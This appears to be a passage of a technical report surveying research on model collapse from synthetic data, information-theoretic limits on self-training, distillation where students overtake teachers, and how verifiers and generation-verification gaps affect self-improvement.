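Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues sort their eight definitions into three loose families: error on real data gets worse, the distribution changes shape, or additional data becomes less valuable. In the regression example, the error with accumulation is 1.55 times the first model's. That counts as collapse if any increase in error is enough, or if collapse means that more data stops helping, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

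Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart because they define collapse differently. In a 2023 experiment by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the model was worse than one trained on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reported that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

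Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not grow catastrophically or without limit in models trained on accumulating web data. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this assessment is not neutral. As far as they know, nobody had connected the definitions based on diversity to assumptions about how data accumulates. The best-known reassuring theorems are about average error, which can stay low even when a model loses rare cases.

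### How much synthetic data is too much?

The largest controlled study here is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, to compare ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model. For rephrased text, the model rewrote web pages in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. For textbook-style text, it wrote new chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the web.

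Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one third textbook text overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two thirds stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was usually near 30%. The best share of textbook text was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale.

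One likely reason for the difference is that rephrased text gets its content from human pages, while a textbook chapter draws mostly on what the generator already contains. A larger generator did not always help. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedic rewrites were consistently worse.

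These results don't directly contradict the claim that 1% synthetic data is harmful, because the two studies treat real data differently. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the real data comes from exactly the distribution on which they test the model. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their real data and tested on cleaner sources such as Wikipedia. Their real data, like synthetic data, was therefore a flawed sample of the target distribution, and rewriting it partly cleaned it. Their study also covers only one round, so it doesn't show what would happen if the resulting models wrote the next round's text.

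### AI text on the web

Estimates of how much web text is machine-written vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The 24% figure from Visokay and colleagues covers all crawlable pages, old and new. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same detector, but Pew reported the raw share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection errors and weighted their sample to match the whole crawl. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others, so Pew's focus on English does not explain its lower figure.

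The share is much higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues put it at over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University found a share of about 35% among websites newly published by mid-2025. The study also found that the range of meanings on the web had narrowed. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the firm Graphite found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that their numbers had stayed about level since. Europol had estimated in 2022 that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

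The web therefore looks much more like accumulation than replacement, with roughly a third to a half of new material involving AI. That share is uncomfortably close to the one-half threshold in Amin and colleagues' theorems, but the comparison is loose because people choose what to publish and developers choose what to train on. AI text is rarer on the sites that developers might favour. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages and around 10% of .com pages. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already hold large collections of human text from before AI text became common, which they can keep using.

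### Has collapse happened in deployed models?

Developers also add synthetic data on purpose, and Kang and colleagues describe several examples. Microsoft pioneered textbook-style pretraining data with its Phi models. The Phi-4 report credits this approach with improving reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts. Meta described a separate training stage for Llama 4 that used synthetic reasoning data. These datasets were selected and targeted, so their success is weak evidence about the effects of training on unfiltered web text.

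This report cites no well-documented case of a deployed model collapsing because of synthetic data, but the evidence is thin. Kang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that catastrophic failures were "not yet widespread", which leaves open whether any had occurred. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such failures appear in experiments whose conditions differ from real practice, but they also said that a loss of diversity was already happening.

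A milder decline would be hard to detect from outside. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training methods and data, so its overall scores could rise while it got worse at rare facts or unusual phrasing. To isolate the effect of synthetic text, a developer would have to train an otherwise identical model without it and compare the two on rare cases. That would be very expensive at the scale of a leading commercial model.

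## Can a student know more than the model that taught it?

Mixing in real data can stop a chain of models from getting worse, but this does not show that a model can learn anything from its own output. The ceiling claim is that a model cannot learn this way. The argument rests on a short theorem and applies to any student whose only source of knowledge is another model's text.

### Why a closed loop gains nothing

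Let $X$ be whatever the model should learn about, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained model. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If training draws on no information about $X$ except what is in $D$, the data-processing inequality states that

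$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)$$

Li and colleagues give a proof that takes two lines. The information that the data and the model jointly hold about $X$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;Z)+I(X;D\mid Z)=I(X;D)+I(X;Z\mid D)$$

The term $I(X;Z\mid D)$ is the information about $X$ that the model adds to the data. By assumption this is zero, so $I(X;Z)=I(X;D)-I(X;D\mid Z)$. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(X;D)$. Random choices during training or sampling don't change this, because they carry no information about $X$.

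In a closed loop, the model at round $t$, written $Z_t$, produces all the data for the next one. Applying the inequality to each round gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

Suppose a museum's chatbot has learned from conflicting web pages that the museum bought a painting in either 1912 or 1921, and it considers both years equally likely. The museum has the chatbot write ten thousand visitor guides and trains a new chatbot on them. The new chatbot may strongly favour one year, but it is still as likely to favour the wrong year as the right one.

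If an archivist checks the guides against the purchase ledger, the loop is open. Li and colleagues write $S$ for such an outside signal and show that the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information that the signal provides about $X$ beyond what the model already has. One verdict from the archivist provides one bit, which is enough to settle the date. An accept-or-reject verdict can provide at most one bit, and it averages only about 0.08 bits if 99% of attempts fail. If the museum had the chatbot check its own guides, the extra term would be zero. A judge that drifts along with the model also stops adding information, so the model is again learning only from itself.

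The inequality is weaker than it may look. First, the theorem allows a closed loop that loses nothing, although Li and colleagues call degradation the predicted outcome. Any loss comes from the sampling and fitting errors described earlier. Second, the inequality limits information, which is different from accuracy. A forecaster who is always wrong about whether it will rain provides as much information as one who is always right, since anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts. A model can therefore become much more accurate in a closed loop if training turns information it already has into better answers.

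### The same limit in statistics

Statisticians use a different measure, Fisher information, for how precisely a sample pins down an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the share of voters who support a policy. More Fisher information allows a smaller margin of error. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that generated data adds none. If $D$ is a real sample and $G$ is data generated from it, the probability of obtaining both is

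$$p_\theta(D,G)=p_\theta(D)\,q(G\mid D)$$

The second factor does not depend on $\theta$, because the generator uses only the real sample. Fisher information depends on how the logarithm of the joint probability changes with $\theta$, so the second factor drops out and $I_{D,G}(\theta)=I_D(\theta)$.

For example, suppose a pollster finds that 60 of 100 surveyed voters support a policy, then simulates 9,900 more voters, each with a 60% chance of supporting it. Treating all 10,000 as real would give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The true figure is still 4.9 points, so the pollster would overstate the poll's precision tenfold.

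Dale and colleagues also prove that the generated data alone contain no more Fisher information than the original sample. If a hospital buys a million simulated patient records, all generated from 200 real ones, it gets at most 200 patients' worth of information about the disease. The hospital might not know this, since the records don't state how many real ones were used.

Generated data can still help when it encodes something a person knows. For example, a developer might add copies of each photograph rotated by a quarter turn, so that a model does not learn to recognise the sky by its position at the top. The copies contain no new observations, but they encode the developer's knowledge that turning a picture does not change what is in it. That knowledge is an outside signal in Li and colleagues' sense.

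### What the inequality leaves out

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard something is to work out. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from their product may take longer than anyone can wait. The product still determines the primes, so anyone who has it already has all the information about them, in the sense defined by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

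Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this makes Shannon's measure a poor guide to the value of training data, since real learners have limited computation. They propose a measure called epiplexity, for the amount of structure that such a learner can extract. The idea is to describe a dataset $D$ in two parts, a program that captures its patterns and whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one with the shortest total description:

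$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(D)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $P(D)$ is the probability it gives the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the other term is the randomness that remains for a learner with that much time. A page of random digits has a lot of randomness and almost no epiplexity, and a page of zeros has hardly any of either. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how much the prediction error falls and how long it keeps falling.

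They tested the measure on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity. Each rule can be specified in eight bits and was applied for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced data that the models could keep learning from.

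The order of the data also matters, although it doesn't affect Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so predicting the moves required working backwards. The models trained on the harder second format extracted more structure. After some fine-tuning, they were also clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but no better at chess puzzles.

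The theory is less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow, and their proof relies on a standard but unproved cryptographic assumption. Their two methods of estimating epiplexity often give values that differ severalfold, though they usually rank datasets in a similar order. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee useful knowledge, since a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task.

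Other researchers have begun to use the idea. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies it to particle physics, where running a simulation turns structure implicit in the equations into data a model can learn from.

### How AlphaZero learned chess from the rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known example of a program that learned from its own output. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by following every line of play to the end and working backwards, a method called minimax. But chess has about $10^{47}$ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Stockfish, the leading chess program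 in 2017, examined 70 million positions a second. At that rate, a computer would need more than $10^{31}$ years to look at each position once.

AlphaZero started with a neural network whose parameters were random. For any position, the network produced a probability $p$ for each legal move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The program explored possible continuations from the current position, guided by the network's estimates. This search produced a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which were usually better than the network's own because they took later moves into account.
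2. It chose a move according to $\pi$ and did the same for the other side, until the game ended.
3. It scored the final position by the rules, with $z=1$ for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. The third penalizes large parameters. After each update, the next search began from better estimates and so produced better targets.

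AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew the other 72. It had also rediscovered the twelve openings that humans play most.

AlphaZero became far stronger by training only on games it generated itself. In Li and colleagues' terms the loop was open, because the rules scored every game correctly. But in Shannon's sense the rules leave nothing to learn, since perfect play follows from them. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's networks had tens of millions of parameters. The parameter count overstates how much the networks learned, but their knowledge was certainly larger than the rules. On their account, the additional structure came from computation. AlphaZero did not have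 time to work out perfect play by minimax, so it had to learn thousands of patterns that a player with unlimited time would never need.

One of Finzi and colleagues' experiments reproduces this trade-off on a small scale. With rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn more and more patterns as their computing budgets grew. Above a certain budget, models did better by writing out intermediate rows and applying the simple rule repeatedly. The best model's epiplexity then dropped abruptly, because a short program could now make the prediction.

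### Facts and consequences

The data-processing inequality rules out learning facts about the world that left no trace in the model, its training data or any outside signal. Self-training cannot reveal the year the museum bought its painting, the result of an experiment nobody has run, or last night's football scores. But a model can still work out consequences of information it already has, such as a proof from known axioms, a faster program for a familiar task or a strong move in chess. These may be new to the model and to everyone else, even though they add no information in Shannon's sense.

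Many questions about the physical world fall between the two. The boiling point of a compound that nobody has made follows, in principle, from quantum mechanics. If the calculation is feasible, a model with the right software can do it without an experiment; otherwise, someone has to make the compound and measure it. Finzi and colleagues extend this reasoning to all natural data, which they say synthetic data could replace if a large enough computer could simulate the underlying processes precisely enough. Existing computers are not powerful enough for this, so measurements are still needed.

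Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system in which tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to completely different outcomes. The model had to predict the system's state so far ahead that knowing the starting point barely helped. It learned roughly which states are common and which are rare, but never learned to predict individual states. In the same way, a simulated atmosphere could teach a model what winters in Oslo are like, but not whether it snowed there on a particular day in 1890.

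A consequence is useful only if the model derives it correctly. AlphaZero could score every finished game correctly by applying the rules. A language model that reasons from what it has read usually has no equally reliable way to check its conclusions, so the next model trained on them will learn its mistakes too.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

What happens to those mistakes depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a teacher labels each photograph in a set as showing a healthy or a diseased leaf, and does so five times. Each label has a 70% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three labels are:

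$$0.7^5+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2\approx 0.84$$

A student that learns the majority answer will therefore be right 84% of the time, although its teacher is right only 70% of the time. If all five labels have the same error whenever one is wrong, the majority is right 70% of the time and the student does no better than its teacher.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose one leaf in five has a harmless discolouration that always fools the teacher, and the teacher labels the others correctly 87.5% of the time, with independent errors. Its overall accuracy is again 70%, but the majority's accuracy can never exceed 80%.

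| Labels per leaf | Independent errors | One leaf in five always fools the teacher | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% | 70% |

More labels remove random error but not systematic error. Li and colleagues make the same point about training signals in general, that unbiased noise cancels over many updates while bias accumulates. The gain from more labels is consistent with the data-processing inequality because, although twenty-five labels contain more information about a leaf than one does, all of that information was already in the teacher.

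Using several models as teachers helps only if they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

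Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities and found an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors. A few extreme questions inflated this figure, and it was between 0.6 and 0.7 on more robust measures. An audit found too few mistakes in the answer key to explain the result, though such mistakes can make models appear to share errors.

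Students do not always copy a teacher's systematic errors exactly. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted errors in teachers and tracked which ones their students picked up through on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each token. One teacher cut its lists short in 48% of samples. Under one common training objective, its student did so in 76% of samples partway through training, then fell back to 25%. When a teacher made this error 78% of the time, the student ended at 63%. Another teacher sometimes replaced a real item code with a particular invented one. Its student learned to depart from the real codes but did not learn to write the invented one in the short training run.

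### How weak players trained a stronger one

A language model trained on many people's work in effect combines their votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether this could make a model better than everyone it learned from. They trained chess models to predict the next move in written records of games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating, a measure of playing strength. The training data included each game's result, but not the rules or the players' ratings.

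When these models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, the ones trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. A weak player may choose sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move still gets the highest probability. The benefit came mostly from a small number of positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

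Whether a student can outperform its teachers depends on how it chooses its moves. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature near zero the model almost always takes the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, a model that samples from its full distribution cannot outperform its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. At low temperature it can, even with a single teacher, provided that the teacher's mistakes are random. Lowering the temperature cuts the tail of the distribution, which removes blunders but also removes rare good moves from the training data if the output is used for training.

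The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Better players make fewer random errors that a model could average out, and none of them has the knowledge that separates them from still better players. The researchers state that their results show a model can remove errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

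A follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), identified two more ways for a model to exceed its sources. The researchers created a world of invented people, places and facts, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned small language models on the experts' writing.

In the first experiment, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. With 100 experts, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. This is possible because about 20 experts agree on the correct answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

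Voting fails when non-experts share a misconception. In the second experiment, the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. A model can learn medicine from doctors and law from lawyers this way, as long as doctors rarely write about law.

The third experiment tested facts that no expert knew. One expert might know where a person was born and another which river runs through that town, so only someone with both facts could name the river. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and more than 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step first. This is a small example of drawing a consequence from known facts, and having both facts did not guarantee that the model would reach the conclusion. Abreu and colleagues note that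 their framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Students can also fall far short of their teachers while appearing to match them. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, general academic subjects and programming, the models scored no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

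The models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its confident tone and tidy structure, but not its knowledge. When asked how one machine-learning method improved on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Raters without expertise or much time could miss such errors, as could anyone who trained a model on a subject they did not understand.

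Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in a test of factual knowledge, its score on that test quickly approached ChatGPT's. They attributed the failure of broad imitation to the small amount of data, roughly a thousandth of what pretraining uses, and concluded that better base models would help more than additional imitation. The study shows how little a student may learn from a limited sample of its teacher's output, but not that a student can't exceed its teacher's knowledge, since the broad imitators stayed far below ChatGPT and the narrow one only approached it on a single test.

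### Students that overtake their teachers

Distillation has since improved a great deal, and several studies from 2026 describe small students that outperformed larger teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six benchmarks, including several mathematics competitions, compared with 73.8% for its teacher. The teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so the student was at less of a disadvantage than the totals suggest. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student scored below its teacher.

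In some of these studies, the student had a source of information besides the teacher. *Dr. OPD* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student overtook a 4-billion-parameter teacher in mathematics when the training method also used the results of the student's own attempts to decide which of the teacher's signals to follow. Plain imitation left a large gap between student and teacher. Because the results of the attempts came from outside the teacher, the student was not necessarily limited to what the teacher knew.

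A student also starts with knowledge from its own pretraining. The inequality then limits it to the combined information in what it already knows and the teacher's data, which can be more than the teacher has. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) separates the areas of a subject where the student is stronger from those where the teacher is. The student outperforms the teacher overall if its advantage in its stronger areas outweighs the gap that remains in the others. Good training therefore has to improve the student's weaker areas without erasing what it already does better.

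Ordinary distillation can undo much of a student's lead over its teacher. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) examined tasks that require a series of actions. Students that began much weaker than their teachers overtook them during training, then lost much of the lead as training continued. The training objective rewards agreement with the teacher, so it eventually pulls the student away from choices that worked better. A modified method, which protected the student's choices in successful attempts, did better than the best intermediate version from ordinary training. It again relied on an outside signal, but needed to know only whether each attempt had succeeded.

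Some students outperform their teachers by producing less varied outputs. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) compressed diffusion models into versions that need far fewer steps and scored considerably better than the originals. The researchers suggest that standard training makes a teacher spread its probability over everything in the data, while the student concentrates on the most typical outputs. The student needs no new knowledge to do this, and low temperature had a similar effect on the chess models.

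A higher score is thus weak evidence that a student knows more. The student may have made fewer random mistakes, kept abilities of its own or learned from an outside check, and an average over a few benchmarks can't show which. Most of the language-model results also come from mathematics and other tasks with clear outcomes. A student that beats its teacher at competition problems could still know far fewer facts about history or medicine, which those tests don't measure.

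## How far can a verifier raise the ceiling?

Several of the students that overtook their teachers had an outside check on their answers. Such a check can raise the ceiling because it can supply information that neither the student nor the teacher has. How far the ceiling rises depends on how reliable the check is. A calculator that checks a model's sums is almost never wrong, but a critic who chooses the best of its short stories has blind spots, and a model that trains on those choices will learn them too.

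### What an imperfect verifier teaches

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier with imperfect knowledge filters it, and the model retrains on what is left. Their theory, like several of the collapse theorems, concerns linear regression. The true rule is $y=x^{\top}\theta^*+\xi$, where $x$ stands for the inputs, $\theta^*$ for the correct weights and $\xi$ for random noise. The model gets its first estimate of $\theta^*$ from a small set of real examples. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example if

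$$|y-x^{\top}\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

The verifier accepts answers close enough to the one it would have given. The constant $\sigma_c$ allows for noise, and a smaller $r$ makes the verifier reject more answers. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$. The model has access only to which examples passed, not to $\theta_c$.

One round of retraining on generated data filtered by a verifier can help a model that has seen little real data, because its first estimate depends heavily on which examples it happened to see. The filter removes the generated examples furthest from the verifier's estimate, so the model moves towards roughly the same place wherever it started. This lowers the variance of the model's estimate but adds some of the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues prove that the new model is better on average if the drop in variance outweighs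 the added bias, provided there is enough generated data to keep new sampling errors small.

After many rounds, only the verifier's estimate matters. If $\hat\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds, then for some constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise}$$

The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round. The model then converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is correct. A more selective verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. Without a verifier, the estimate does not move toward any particular value, and more data can only stop it from drifting.

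Suppose a model estimates the average rent per square metre in a town. The true figure is €20, but the estate agent who checks the model's output believes it is €19. For simplicity, assume that generated data is unlimited and that each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the agent's. The table shows the expected squared error for a model that starts with few real listings (a typical error of €2) and one that starts with many (€0.50).

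| Rounds | Few listings, agent believes €20 | Few listings, agent believes €19 | Many listings, agent believes €19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the mistaken agent, the model that started with few listings improves for two rounds and then gets slightly worse. The model that started with many gets worse immediately, because its estimate was already better than the agent's. So a verifier that helps a weak model can make a strong one worse, and developers need better verifiers as their models improve.

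Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in an image generator. They trained it on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network scored how real each picture looked, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better). The best filtered model reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, quality got much worse.

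However, the strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real pictures. The generator was never trained on most of them, but it received some of their information through the selection of which generated pictures to keep. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The filter also rejected too many of the digits that were hard to draw, which limited variety.

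In its language experiment, the team fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles, using an eighth of a standard dataset. In each of 15 further rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the team kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting level.

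In this experiment, too, the verifier had human-made answers that the model did not see directly. The two experiments are good evidence that a model can gain information from a verifier through a long series of accept-or-reject decisions. They do not test whether a model can improve with a verifier that has no more information than the model does.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can act as its own verifier if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a formal measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of model $f$'s answers, such as the share that are correct. If $f_g$ stands for the same model after a verifier $g$ has filtered its answers, as in generate-check-retrain, the generation-verification gap is the improvement due to the filter:

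$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

In self-improvement, the verifier $g$ is the same model as the generator $f$. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and as a verifier it accepts 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct and 20 wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are therefore correct, compared with 60% of all its answers, so the gap is 13 percentage points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero no matter how strict it was. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 13 out of 40 points, or about a third.

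The gap is measured before any retraining because a model's score can rise after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to its judgment. In the experiments, some models improved partly because they had learned to write answers in the format the test required.

Song and colleagues tested several families of open-weight models available in 2024. They drew 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model grade them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models mostly had no positive gap. With the more stable grading methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model graded another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger verifiers and smaller for stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

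The kind of question mattered as much as the size of the model. The table compares trivia questions with four-by-four sudoku puzzles for three Qwen-2 models.

| Parameters | Trivia: correct answers | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: correct answers | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

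A model that does not know who wrote a song usually can't tell whether its guess is right either, so it gains almost nothing from grading its own trivia answers. A sudoku solution is easy to check by going through the rows, columns and blocks, and the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by checking its solutions this way. The smaller models gained nothing because they could not carry out the check.

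Self-grading also soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models had generated and approved themselves, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. A model with 72 billion parameters took about as many rounds as one with 7 billion. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models had rejected unusual correct answers. Keeping only answers that passed several different grading methods generally gave a larger gap than using one method.

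### Facts, computation and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for three different things. Computational gaps arise when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as with sudoku. Factual gaps resemble the difference between recalling a name and recognising it on a list. Aesthetic gaps concern taste. Many people can recognise a great novel they could never have written. Answers to computational and factual questions can be objectively right or wrong, but there is no objective measure of which novel is better.

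To see how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. All the models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it, though further training usually closed the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly. None of these changes were visible in the training loss, which developers usually monitor.

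The researchers also rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer, and the models soon stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, the models accepted both the old and the new. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often omit this too, since an article about a city's new mayor rarely lists everyone who is no longer mayor. A developer who used such a model to screen web pages could keep outdated ones alongside current ones.

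Leading commercial models had gaps too. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it checks a correct and a wrong score for the same game separately, it will accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. More reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy. The models were also worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given pop chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later, which resembles the confusion over updated facts.

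These gaps seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' trivia results, probably because the two teams asked models to judge different answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model's own mistake is by definition one that it finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues also found gaps mainly for facts that models had seen a moderate number of times, and hardly any for very rare or very familiar ones. Self-training normally uses the model's own answers, so Song and colleagues' near-zero gap is probably the better guide to how much it can improve factual knowledge. Even a large gap would only help a model recover facts it had once read, so it could not supply the score of a game that never appeared in its training data.

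### Where checking is exact

Computational problems offer much more room for improvement, especially if a program can check the solutions. In mathematics, researchers can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement as written follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

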